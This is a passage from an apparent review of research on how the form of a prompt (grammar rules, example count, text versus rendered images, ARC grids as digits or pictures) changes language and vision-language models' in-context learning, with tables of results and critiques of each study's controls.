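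A model may also have trouble working out how a general rule applies to a particular sentence. Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Grammar*, tested this with Xibe, a close relative of Manchu, and Chintang, a language of Nepal. One prompt listed the relevant dictionary entries and grammar rules for the sentence. The other arranged the same rules into a step-by-step analysis of the sentence, with blanks for the model to fill in the meanings of words and phrases. For Chintang, the analysis raised Qwen3-8B's SBERT score from 46.2 to 64.8 and the larger Gemma 4 31B's from 63.1 to 73.5. The gains for Xibe were smaller, at 7.1 and 2.0 points.

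The paper describes the two prompts as containing the same linguistic information, but the analysis also identifies each word's grammatical role and which words belong together. These facts came from expert annotations of the test sentences, whereas a model given the list of rules has to work them out. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of presentation, but it does show that the models could use grammar once someone else had analysed the sentence. When Pei and colleagues trained models to write such analyses themselves, the models learned the format but often got the content wrong, and the gains were small and inconsistent.

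Tests so far have supported the narrower claim that passages from a grammar book add little to a dictionary and well-chosen example sentences. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, tested it more stringently by using reinforcement learning to train models to use such materials. The reward was chrF, a version of ChrF++ that counts only characters. Each prompt contained dictionary entries, a few similar sentence pairs and, where available, two passages from a grammar.

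Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 18 to 27 on translation into five languages that were absent from the training, including Kalamang. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct translations lowered the average to 9, although it did better than reinforcement learning on the training languages. Rewarding good translations therefore seems to have taught the model a more general skill of using what is in the prompt.

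To find out which materials mattered, Šnajdr and colleagues trained and tested separate models with one kind of material removed. For English to Kalamang, the scores were:

| Material in the prompt | chrF |
|---|---|
| Dictionary, sentences and grammar | 34.6 |
| Dictionary and sentences | 33.2 |
| Dictionary and grammar | 27.3 |
| Sentences and grammar | 26.3 |
| None | 17.0 |

Removing the grammar lowered the score by 1.4 points, compared with 7.3 for the sentences and 8.4 for the dictionary. In the other translation direction, removing the grammar lowered the score by only 0.2 points. So even a model trained to use grammar passages benefited little from them. This may be partly because the researchers selected the passages that shared the longest sequences with the text to be translated, a method better suited to finding the same words than the right rule. A fairer test would give the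 model the rules that each sentence requires.

### Wording, order and the number of examples

Translation makes it hard to match content because a language has so many words and rules. De Wynter tested four models on nine much simpler tasks, such as deciding whether a string contains an even number of zeros, whether one string is the reverse of another, or whether a series of moves leads out of a maze. Each model made 1.89 million predictions, across seven styles of prompt and with up to 100 examples.

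The prompt styles included examples alone, a description in words, a formal definition of the task, and "chain-of-thought" prompts that required intermediate steps in a set format. Another style, "word salad", kept the examples but replaced the description with random words. Each task had five test sets, one resembling the examples and four increasingly different from them, for instance with larger mazes.

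All the styles improved with more examples, and average accuracy was usually highest with 50 or 100. Accuracy rose faster with examples alone than with a description and examples. On one maze task, prompts containing only examples had the lowest average accuracy of any style when there were two examples (9%) and the highest when there were 100 (77%). Evaluators who each test only one number of examples could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which style works better.

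The meaningless instructions started far behind, with some scores at zero, but came close to the ordinary prompts as examples accumulated. De Wynter gives a mathematical reason to expect this. If Y is a possible answer, p the instruction and e₁ to eₖ the examples, then, leaving out a term for the question itself,

$$P(Y\mid p,e_1,\dots,e_k)\propto P(Y)\,P(p\mid Y)\,P(e_1\mid Y)\cdots P(e_k\mid Y)$$

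If an instruction carries about as much information as a single example, its share of the evidence shrinks as k grows, because the instruction contributes one factor and the examples contribute k. But a complete statement of the rule can exclude every wrong answer, and its factor would then outweigh any number of examples. The experiment therefore shows that these models could often do without a meaningful instruction when they had many examples, but not that instructions in general stop mattering.

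Random words lowered accuracy much more when they also replaced the text of the worked examples in step-by-step prompts. Average accuracy fell to 23%, largely because the models' answers no longer followed the required format.

Step-by-step prompts gave the best average result on four of the nine tasks, but they also seemed the most sensitive to changes in the test data. De Wynter fitted a line to accuracy across the five test sets and found an average slope of −1.4 for step-by-step prompts, compared with −0.5 for descriptions and −0.4 for examples alone. The worked steps may tie the model more closely to the kind of case they illustrate. The evidence for greater sensitivity is not strong, because the slope for step-by-step prompts has a standard deviation of 1.9 and GPT-4o, at −2.7, accounts for much of the average. De Wynter also notes that the sensitivity is hard to see once wrong answers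 are separated from badly formatted ones, so the prompts may have disrupted the format of the answers more than the reasoning.

Reordering the examples changed accuracy only slightly, although several earlier studies found models sensitive to order. Drawing a fresh set of examples for each question lowered GPT-4o's accuracy. Surprisingly, GPT-4o did at least as well when every example had the answer "no". Such examples cannot show what separates a "yes" from a "no", so the model must have got that distinction from another source, such as the description or its training.

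All four models in the study (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE) date from 2023 and 2024, and none is a reasoning model. De Wynter excluded reasoning models because an experimenter cannot control their built-in step-by-step reasoning, and expects them to do better on these tasks but remain sensitive to changes in the test data. The tasks also do not represent everyday prompts, since their inputs are strings of symbols and all but one of the tasks require a yes-or-no decision.

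## Giving the same content as text or as an image

Text and images are easier to match in content than a grammar book and a set of example sentences, because a program can draw the same words as a picture. Models often do worse with the picture. They may misread it, or read it correctly and still fail to use what they read.

In most multimodal models, text enters the language model directly as tokens, while an image first passes through a vision encoder. This separate network converts the image into vectors the language model can process.

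### The extracted-text control

Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, gave models the same problems in three conditions:

- Text: the original problem.
- Image: the same problem drawn in black letters on a white background.
- Extracted text: the model first transcribes the image, then solves the problem from its own transcription.

Adding and subtracting the accuracy on extracted text splits the gap between text and image into two parts:

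$$\text{acc}_{\text{text}}-\text{acc}_{\text{image}}=(\text{acc}_{\text{text}}-\text{acc}_{\text{extracted}})+(\text{acc}_{\text{extracted}}-\text{acc}_{\text{image}})$$

The first bracket is the loss caused by misread symbols or changed formatting when the model's transcription replaces the original text. The second is the further loss when the model works directly from the image, even though it can transcribe the image.

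On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 75.53% with text, 70.87% with images and 76.40% with extracted text. The split is therefore

$$4.66=-0.87+5.53$$

Transcription did not lower the model's score, and the whole loss came from working directly from the image. Three other small models showed much the same pattern, and the average gap across all four was 7.2 points.

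The equation holds whatever the cause, so interpreting it requires assuming that a model reads a problem as well while solving it as while transcribing it. A model may read more carefully when it has to copy every symbol, in which case the second bracket would include misreadings that happen only during solving. But at least some of the errors are not misreadings. In one problem, Qwen3-VL-8B had to count the pairs of integers with a² + b² ≤ 25. It answered correctly from the text. From the image, it restated the condition correctly but miscounted, giving 63 instead of 81.

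Lau and colleagues also checked how often wrong answers came with a correct transcription:

| Qwen3-VL-8B, image input | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct transcription | 351 | 133 |
| Incorrect transcription | 5 | 11 |

The model transcribed the problem correctly in 133 (92%) of the 144 cases where its answer was wrong. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model transcribed 97% of all the problems correctly. It also gets about 122 problems wrong when given the original text, so most of the 133 errors probably have nothing to do with the image. Only the about 22 extra errors with images need explaining. A more direct test would count the correct transcriptions among the problems that the model solves from text but not from the image.

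Changing the prompt helped some models. Telling Qwen2.5-VL-3B to describe the image before solving the problem raised its score from 39.9% to 52.1%, slightly above its text score of 50.9%. The same instruction hardly changed Qwen3-VL-8B's score. The Qwen2.5-VL-3B result is an exception to Lau and colleagues' conclusion that prompting cannot close the gap between image and text scores.

The gap persists in newer models. Averaged over Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.6 Flash, it was 2.5 percentage points on MATH-500 and 7.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Lau and colleagues describe the gap as more pronounced on the harder test, which is true in percentage points but not for the relative increase in errors. With images, the average error rate rose by about 70% on MATH-500, from 3.5% to 6.0%, and by about a third on GPQA Diamond, from 22.7% to 30.2%. These results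 also lack an extracted-text score, so they don't show how much of the gap is due to misreading.

### When the control fails

*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison of five input modes, across seven models and seven benchmarks. The modes were text alone, an image containing everything, an image with the instruction typed separately, and two forms of transcription. In one form, the model transcribed the image and solved the problem in a single answer. In the other, it transcribed the image first and then used that transcription to solve the problem in a separate run, as in the extracted-text control.

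Their results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, show that the control doesn't always work:

| Model | Text | Image | Extracted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 94.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 87.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3% | 95.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 68.2% |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the split again attributes the whole loss to working directly from the image. For GPT-5.2, it would give a loss of 28 points from reading and a gain of 28 points from working directly from the image. That makes little sense, because the model solved the problems as well from images as from text, so the transcription procedure must have introduced errors of its own.

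On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, Qwen3-VL-8B solved 83% from images but none from its own transcriptions of them. Sun and colleagues suggest that transcription removed the indentation, which carries meaning in Python. Testing a model on its own transcriptions is therefore an informative control when accuracy is close to that on the original. When it is far lower, the evaluator has to inspect the transcriptions before concluding that the model reads images poorly.

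### Fonts, layouts and real pages

How text is rendered in an image can matter as much as the choice between text and image. Sun and colleagues found that the font alone could change accuracy by up to 47 points, and that a handwriting font lowered it the most. Most models lost little accuracy when images were reduced to half the original resolution, but did much worse below that.

Some rendering effects have little to do with legibility. When Lau and colleagues rendered the MATH-500 problems as square images with white text on black, Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 70.9% to 62.4%. It still scored 74.0% on text extracted from those images. An evaluator who tests only one rendering could report a gap between text and image of either 5 or 13 points for the same model and problems.

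Models sometimes did better on real documents when given images instead of text. On QASPER, a dataset of questions about research papers, GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% with the text of the paper and 77.3% with images of its pages. The other four models tested on it also scored higher with images. Results on Wikipedia screenshots were mixed.

Sun and colleagues attribute the reversal to training, which probably included many document pages that look like these. Their control supports this only in part. When they rendered the papers' plain text as images, without the original layout, GPT-5.2 still scored 70.5%, so about three quarters of its gain did not depend on realistic pages. InternVL3-8B did better with the plain-text images (62.6%) than with the real pages (54.4%). Something about the long text prompts seems to have lowered the models' scores.

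The text and the page images may also have differed in content. The authors say they removed questions that depend on tables and figures, but their appendix labels the same scores as results for those questions. If the appendix is right, the images contained information that the text lacked.

### Reasoning not reached or not started

The two studies explain the gap differently. Lau and colleagues think the model reasons but the image doesn't properly engage the abilities it uses on text, whereas Sun and colleagues think the model often doesn't start reasoning at all.

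Their main evidence is that answers were 5 to 19 times shorter for images than for text. In one problem, a hiker has covered 6 miles of a 12-mile trail in two hours and wants to average 4 miles per hour overall. Given the text, Qwen3-VL-8B worked out that one hour and 6 miles remained, and answered 6. Given the image, it wrote only "12". The researchers also classified 4,195 errors. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of the errors with text and 16.7% with images, while the shares of factual and logical errors hardly changed, which is consistent with a model skipping its working when given an image.

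Lau and colleagues checked answer length too and found almost no difference. Both studies tested Qwen3-VL-8B, but with different prompts:

| Qwen3-VL-8B | Sun and colleagues | Lau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the prompt requests | Only the final answer, in tags | Step-by-step reasoning, then the answer |
| Average length, text | 618 characters | 949 tokens |
| Average length, image | 32 characters | 985 tokens |
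| Accuracy, text | 93.6% (GSM8K) | 75.5% (MATH-500) |
| Accuracy, image | 30.7% (GSM8K) | 70.9% (MATH-500) |

The explanations are compatible. Without an instruction to show working, an image can lead the model to answer immediately, and accuracy collapses. When the prompt includes that instruction, the model writes as much as it would for text, but a smaller accuracy gap remains that length can't explain. The problems differ as well as the prompts, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the prompts alone. Running both prompts on the same problems, in all three conditions used by Lau and colleagues, would show how much each explanation contributes.

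Each team also narrowed the gap by training. Sun and colleagues collected a model's own reasoning on text problems, kept the cases with correct answers, and fine-tuned the model to produce the same reasoning from images of those problems. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on GSM8K images rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, and its accuracy on text did not fall. Accuracy was only 1.3 points lower in a variant that also kept the reasoning that led to wrong answers. The model seems to have learned mainly to write out its working, which supports their explanation, though they acknowledge that their evidence does not establish the cause.

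Lau and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on problems it solved from text but not from an image. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 images from 70.9% to 82.4%. Training on the text versions of the same problems raised it to 79.3%, so most of the gain came from generally better problem-solving. The model still transcribed 484 of the 500 problems correctly after training, which rules out better reading as the reason.

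Both studies change the form of a question, but neither gives the models a new task to learn. The prompts contain no examples or new rules, and the models already know the maths. The results therefore show what can go wrong when a probe is an image, but not whether a model can learn a rule from images.

### Learning a hidden rule from pictures

In *TwinICL*, Xue, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly with 38 tasks built from 12 simple shapes, such as hearts and triangles. Each task applies a rule to a row of shapes, and the prompt doesn't state the rule. If the rule is to pick the second of five, the answer for "pentagon, heart, square, triangle, circle" is "heart". The prompt gives the model up to 16 examples and then a new row. The rows appear either as lists of names or as pictures, but the answers are always text.

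All six open models did worse with pictures at every number of examples. With 16 examples, the gap ranged from 12 to 29 points and averaged 20. Averaging the models' scores within each family of tasks gives:

| Family | Tasks | Example of a rule | Text | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 7 | Give the second of five shapes | 76% | 44% |
| Relation | 10 | Answer "foo" if two shapes match, otherwise "bar" | 63% | 61% |
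| Aggregation | 2 | Count the shapes | 83% | 67% |
| Transformation | 19 | Reverse a row of seven shapes | 37% | 12% |

Six of the ten tasks compare two neighbouring shapes in a row of seven, and on those the models were close to guessing with both text and images. The small gap for relations therefore doesn't mean that the models learned these rules well from images.

Xue and colleagues also ran a stated-rule control, using GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on five tasks with large gaps:

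| Prompt | GPT-5.4, text | GPT-5.4, pictures | Qwen3.5, text | Qwen3.5, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 100% | 81.0% | 97.6% | 45.4% |
| Rule and 16 examples | 100% | 93.2% | 97.8% | 70.4% |
| 16 examples only | 67.8% | 59.4% | 64.8% | 38.2% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the prompt states the rule. The gap between text and pictures is 6.8 points with the rule and 8.4 without it for GPT-5.4, and 27.4 with it and 26.6 without it for Qwen3.5. On average, having to infer the rule added almost nothing to the gap, so the models' trouble with pictures was mostly in applying a rule they had been given.

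Despite the near-zero average, results varied widely between tasks. When Qwen3.5 had to infer the rule, its gap grew from 28 to 79 points for finding the most frequent shape but shrank from 51 to 8 points for merging repeated neighbours. With only five tasks and one draw of examples, that average could easily be a coincidence.

The two models seem to fail for different reasons. Turning on GPT-5.4's built-in reasoning raised its score with pictures from 59.4% to 98.6%, so it could evidently identify the shapes well enough. The same change lowered Qwen3.5's score from 38.2% to 26.6%. Qwen3.5 reached 97.0% only when it was also told to learn the task from the examples and given a correct caption listing the shapes in each picture. Without the captions, it scored 61.8%. Because the researchers supplied the captions, this doesn't show whether Qwen3.5 misread the shapes or read them correctly and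 failed to use them. Giving Qwen3.5 captions it had written itself would provide the missing control, which tests the model on text it extracted from the pictures.

The gap can also reverse. With reasoning on and no instruction, GPT-5.4 scored 70.8% with text and 98.6% with pictures. A one-sentence instruction to learn the task from the examples raised the text score to 100%. An evaluator who omitted that sentence could have concluded that GPT-5.4 learns better from pictures.

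The experiment also changes the format of the examples and the final question together, so it cannot distinguish between difficulty learning from pictures and difficulty answering a question about one. Separating the two would require mixed conditions, such as text examples followed by a picture.

### Learning from diagrams and manuals

In everyday life, people are more likely to teach with a diagram or an assembly manual than with rows of shapes. *MMCL-Bench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) contains 102 tasks of this kind, including modified board games, furniture-style assembly and patterns to infer from a video. The best model, GPT-5.4 with reasoning on, solved 26.5% of them.

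They then took 24 tasks whose content they could put into words, and tested the same model on different versions:

| What the model received | Tasks solved | Grading criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Test case only, without the teaching material | 0% | 41.4% |
| Original teaching material and test case | 37.5% | 79.3% |
| The same, with the test case also described in text | 62.5% | 85.0% |
| Everything in text, without images | 75.0% | 87.1% |

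The model solved six more tasks when the test case was described in text, which suggests that it had often misread a position or a colour. It solved another three when everything was in text. The researchers wrote the text versions themselves and consolidated the material in the process, so the text was cleaner as well as easier to read. The difference of 37.5 points therefore overstates the effect of the format alone. The baseline of zero also depends on the all-or-nothing scoring, since the model met two fifths of the criteria without any of the teaching material.

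Models also have trouble finding the right page in a long manual. In a small test on assembly manuals, giving the model the page number raised the share of criteria it met from 59.0% to 70.5%, but it still solved none of the tasks. An evaluator who presents a task as a manual should therefore include a condition that points to the relevant page, so that errors in finding the page aren't mistaken for errors in reading the image.

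### Whether models use the pictures in the examples

An example with an image usually also contains text, such as a question and its answer, and a model might learn from that text and ignore the image. dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025), in *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, studied seven models that captioned images after seeing captioned examples. They examined the models' attention patterns, which show how strongly each part of the input feeds into the output, and concluded that the models relied mainly on the text and failed to use the images.

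Captioning is a poor test of learning from examples. A model can caption an image well without learning anything from the examples, so it has little reason to look at their images. *Mimicking or Reasoning* (2025) separates tasks that are well defined without examples, such as captioning, from tasks that only the examples define, such as working out what an unknown operator does. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* had already shown that text examples can help by showing the format of an answer.

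*OMIBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad-level problems with several images each, includes a more direct control. It compares giving the examples with their text and images to giving them with only their text. The problem to be solved keeps its images in both conditions. If accuracy is the same, the example images did not help.

Results on the shape tasks suggest that at least some models use example images. With 16 picture examples and no instruction, GPT-5.4 reversed a row of seven shapes correctly 96% of the time. The examples' text contained only the reversed rows, so the model could hardly have found the rule without using the pictures.

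*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether examples make a model look more carefully at a new image. The study used images that contradict what models expect, such as a peacock with three legs or a diamond-shaped stop sign. Without examples, a model tends to answer that the peacock has two legs. Sixteen examples raised the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, by 27.2 points on such images and by 2.9 points on ordinary ones. This difference suggests that the examples taught more than the answer format, which should have helped with both kinds of image, but some of the difference arose because accuracy on ordinary images was already near its ceiling.

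The model had to count the legs in the new image to give the right number, so the gain shows that it used that image, but not that it used the images in the examples. The text of an example, such as a question about a dog's legs with the answer 5, is enough to signal that the usual answer may be wrong. The control from *OMIBench* would show whether the model used the example images or only the text. Wang and colleagues found that shuffling the answers in the examples made little difference for small models, so those models seem to have ignored much of the examples' content, including the text.

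The examples also did little for abilities that the models lacked. When the models counted between 8 and 16 plain shapes, a task that sets up no misleading expectation, examples helped with some numbers and hurt with others, such as 10 and 15. In the terms used for in-context learning with text, this looks more like task recognition than task learning.

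## Grid puzzles given as numbers, as images and as games

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, is a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second, for instance by mirroring a shape or letting coloured blocks fall. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

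ARC is useful for testing the effect of presentation because a program can write any grid as numbers or draw it as a picture without losing information. People see coloured grids, while language models usually get rows of digits, with 0 for black, 3 for green and so on. A row of black, green and black cells becomes 0 3 0. The prompt never states the puzzle's rule, so the model also has to learn it.

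Models first did well on ARC when the grids were given as digits. In 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 88% at its high-effort setting. *EasyARC* (Unsal and Akkus, 2025) found that leading models still scored close to 0% when they received only images.

### The same puzzles as digits and as pictures

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) compared the two forms on ConceptARC, a benchmark similar to ARC but easier. Its 480 tasks cover 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with ten rules per concept and three test grids per rule. They tested o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without the ability to write and run Python code. The models had to state the rule in words and give the output grid as digits. The human results come from an earlier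 study, in which people saw the grids as images and drew their answers in an editor.

| Medium reasoning effort | Digits | Images | Digits, with Python | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 75.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 55.0% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 5.8% |
| People | – | 73% | – | – |

When the grids were given as digits, o3 did about as well as people. Its 4-point lead is weak evidence that it did better, because the 480 tasks test only 160 rules. The standard error of o3's score is between 1.9 and 3.3 points, depending on how strongly results for the same rule are correlated. The order of the other two models, Claude and Gemini, depends on how strictly the researchers graded the format. Claude's score rises from 60.2% to 72.5%, above Gemini's, if they accept grids with extra brackets or commas.

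With images and no Python, every model lost at least 55 points. The models often got the size of the grid wrong. They also had to translate colours into digits for the answer, which people drawing in an editor did not have to do, so the gap reflects more than the difficulty of learning from pictures. With Python, o3 could use image-processing software to recover some of what it had misread, much as the extracted-text control does with a transcription.

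Other work confirms that reading such grids was hard in itself. In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026), Claude Opus had to find the filled cells in drawings of 15-by-15 grids. Its F1 score, which combines the share of filled cells it found with the share of its answers that were right, was 29.6%. Marking the right number of cells at random would score between 11% and 42%, depending on how full the grid was. Adding gridlines raised the score only to 32.6%.

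### Scoring the rule as well as the grid

A right grid doesn't show that the solver found the rule that the puzzle's designer had in mind. Beger and colleagues therefore sorted the stated rules into three classes. An intended rule expresses the designer's idea. An unintended rule fits all the example pairs but relies on some other pattern, and an incorrect rule does not fit the examples. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects and leave the rest:

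| Solver | Rule, in short | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Intended |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions | Intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two | Unintended |
| o3 | Remove every shape of the smallest size | Incorrect |

Gemini's rule fits the examples only because of the particular shapes and colours in them. It produced a wrong grid here, but an unintended rule can also produce the right one. In another puzzle, the solver has to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude instead found the least frequent values and chose the second smallest of them, which happened to be the middle colour.

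With digits and Python, about 27% of o3's right grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. Combining the results for right and wrong grids shows how often each model stated the intended rule across all 480 tasks:

| With Python | Right grid, digits | Intended rule, digits | Right grid, images | Intended rule, images |
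|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

Accuracy overstates how often o3 found the intended rule from digits and understates how often it found it from images. With images, o3 produced correct grids 46 points less often than with digits but stated the intended rule only 17 points less often, so much of its trouble with images came after it had found the rule. Claude's corresponding drops were 48 points for grids and 43 for rules, so it usually failed to find the intended rule from images. With digits, o3 beat Claude by 20 points on grids, but the two stated the intended rule equally often.

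The human figure is less certain than the others. The earlier study collected no rules from people whose grids were wrong, and the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that came with correct grids. Excluding the unclassified rules raises the human share of unintended or incorrect rules from 7% to 9%. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. The missing data also prevent a comparison across all tasks. People stated the intended rule in at least 54% of tasks, but the exact figure is unknown.

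Classifying the rules takes judgement. To check it, four annotators independently classified 192 rules, and on average two annotators agreed on 84.8% of them. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The average kappa was 0.70, which implies a chance agreement of about one half. This is good enough to support a difference as large as 27% against 7%, provided that the annotators judged people and models alike. They may not have done, since some of the human rules mention buttons in the editor and so reveal who wrote them.

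The classes also describe a model's overall behaviour better than its behaviour on any one task. When each model attempted 48 of the tasks three times, the overall share of rules in each class stayed stable, but the rule for a given task fell into the same class all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases.

Using a model's stated rule as evidence also assumes that the model used that rule. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the model's own grid in over 90% of the cases they could check. This makes the rules useful evidence, but a model could also produce a grid another way and then describe it accurately.

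### Whether digits invite shortcuts

People might take the same shortcuts if they had to work from digits. The comparison between 27% and 7% can't settle this because it changes both the solver and the presentation. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested it, but say they are disputing a different claim, that high scores on digits show humanlike abstraction. The evidence against that claim is strong, since Gemini's rule about colour numbers could fail if someone recoloured the shapes, whatever people would do with the same digits. But the study does not show that people and models would reason differently from the same material.

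The results for o3 without Python allow a rough comparison of digits and images within one model. Across its low- and medium-effort runs, 21% of its correct grids from digits came with an unintended rule, compared with 4 of 59 (7%) from images. This fits the idea that digits encourage shortcuts. However, incorrect rules were more common with images, and about 30% of correct grids in both forms came with either an unintended or an incorrect rule. The 59 puzzles o3 solved from images were probably also the easier ones.

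In a small additional experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced each digit with a symbol, such as 3 with @ and 4 with #. The digits were already arbitrary labels, and the rules stayed the same. GPT-5.2's average accuracy over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC's public evaluation puzzles and from 23% to 15% on those of ARC-AGI-2, its harder 2025 successor. The researchers conclude that training on ARC puzzles has fitted the model to the usual digits.

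Unfamiliar symbols could also explain the drop, as in Ghosh and colleagues' artificial languages. Shuffling the digits, so that 3 stands for red and 2 for green, would be a better test because it would remove the usual link between digits and colours without introducing unfamiliar symbols.

There is separate evidence that models know the format. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) quotes reasoning from Gemini 3 Deep Think that refers to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are ARC's usual colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The Foundation, which runs the official competitions, believes that models have trained on enough similar puzzles to need much less adaptation at test time. Part of what looks like learning a new rule may therefore be task recognition, even if the puzzle is new.

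The text format also matters. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) compared nine formats before choosing comma-separated values for its system's grids.

### Finding the rule from images and applying it to digits

If models can find rules in pictures but have trouble producing the grid, it makes sense to use each form for the step it suits. Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, had a model state the rule after seeing the examples in one form and then apply it in the same or another form. They report these scores on ARC:

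| Model | Digits, no separate rule step | Rule from digits, applied to digits | Rule from images, applied to digits | Rule from images, applied to images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.25% | 10.5% | 13.5% | 6.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.0% | 35.25% | 38.75% | 23.75% |
| o4-mini | 42.25% | 42.5% | 45.5% | 25.0% |

(The paper's running text gives 37.25% and 40.75% for the two middle Gemini scores, but the difference between them is the same.)

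Applying the rule to images lowers the two stronger models' scores by 15.0 and 20.5 points. Finding the rule in images raises scores by only 3.0 to 3.5 points, or 12 to 14 puzzles if the set has 400. A gain that small could be chance for any one model, although all three improved.

The researchers conclude that images are better for finding rules and digits for applying them. This seems to contradict ConceptARC, where all three models stated the intended rule less often from images. The second step probably explains the difference. When the model applied the rule to digits, it saw the example grids again, this time as digits, so it could correct or ignore a poor rule. The experiment therefore shows that a rule found in images is a useful addition to the digits, but not that images alone are a better source of rules. Testing whether they are would require leaving the examples out of the second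 step.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, also separated the steps, but divided them differently. A model first described each image without seeing the others, so the descriptions could not reveal the rule. It then solved the puzzle with the descriptions added. On Mini-ARC, which has smaller grids, this raised GPT-4o's score from 8.05% to 20.13%.

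The researchers also examined failed answers and attributed about 80% of them to misperception. That share probably overestimates how many failures better perception would fix, because they assigned each failure to the earliest mistake. If a model misread an example but would have missed the rule anyway, the failure still counted as misperception. Even with the descriptions, GPT-4o failed four fifths of the puzzles.

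A model built for images can do much better. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) trained a small vision network only on ARC puzzles, treating each one as a picture to turn into another picture. It solved 54.5% of the test puzzles, and a combination of several such networks solved 60.4%, which matches a reported human average. These scores are limited evidence about in-context learning. The network receives the exact colour of each cell, so it has no photograph-like image to misread. It also trains on the examples of each new puzzle for about 70 seconds before answering, which changes its weights, so the result does not show that a model can learn the rules from a prompt.

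### Newer models read grids better

The scores from images in ConceptARC are out of date for the best models. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, tested seven models on Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They gave every board both as text and as an image. In the interactive version, where the model made up to three moves at a time, the share of levels solved was:

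| Model | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 85.3% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 32.4% | 5.8% |

GPT-6.1 and Gemini did about equally well with text and images. The small open model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking did far worse with images, mainly because it miscounted rows and columns. It could give the coordinates of a marked cell 83.3% of the time from text but 23.3% from an image. Adding numbers along the image's edges raised the image score to 75.4%. Open models also had trouble with pictures in Xue and colleagues' shape tasks, which is consistent with this difference between models.

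A hard task can hide how much worse a model does with images than with text. When Qwen had to give its whole plan for a Sokoban level at once, it solved 8.9% of levels from text and 1.3% from images, a gap of 7.6 points. In a maze game with the same kind of drawing but easier planning, the gap was 35.1 points. The gap was larger because Qwen could solve about half the mazes from text, which left more room for its score to drop with images, not because it was worse at seeing them.

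These games state their rules, so they show that the best models can now read and use a grid in an image, but not whether those models infer rules equally well from numbers and images. ARC-AGI-2 doesn't show this either, because its scores combine reading the grid, finding the rule and applying it. Reported progress on ARC-AGI-2 has been fast. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives a score of 24.03% for the winner of the 2025 competition, in which computing power was limited, and a personal blog post, *gap between human frontier models*, described the benchmark as "almost saturated" by March 2026. Beger and colleagues did not score the rules given by newer models, so it is unknown whether those models give the intended rule more often as their accuracy rises.

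### Learning a game by playing it

In ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, the model has to learn by acting. Each task is a small game on a 64-by-64 grid, with no instructions or stated goal. The model presses a key or clicks on a cell, sees what changes, and has to work out the rules and how to win. Later levels combine what the model had to learn in earlier ones. The games are a separate form of presentation because the model has to produce its own examples.

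The score depends on the number of actions. If people need h actions for a level and the model needs a, its score for that level is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}\right)$$

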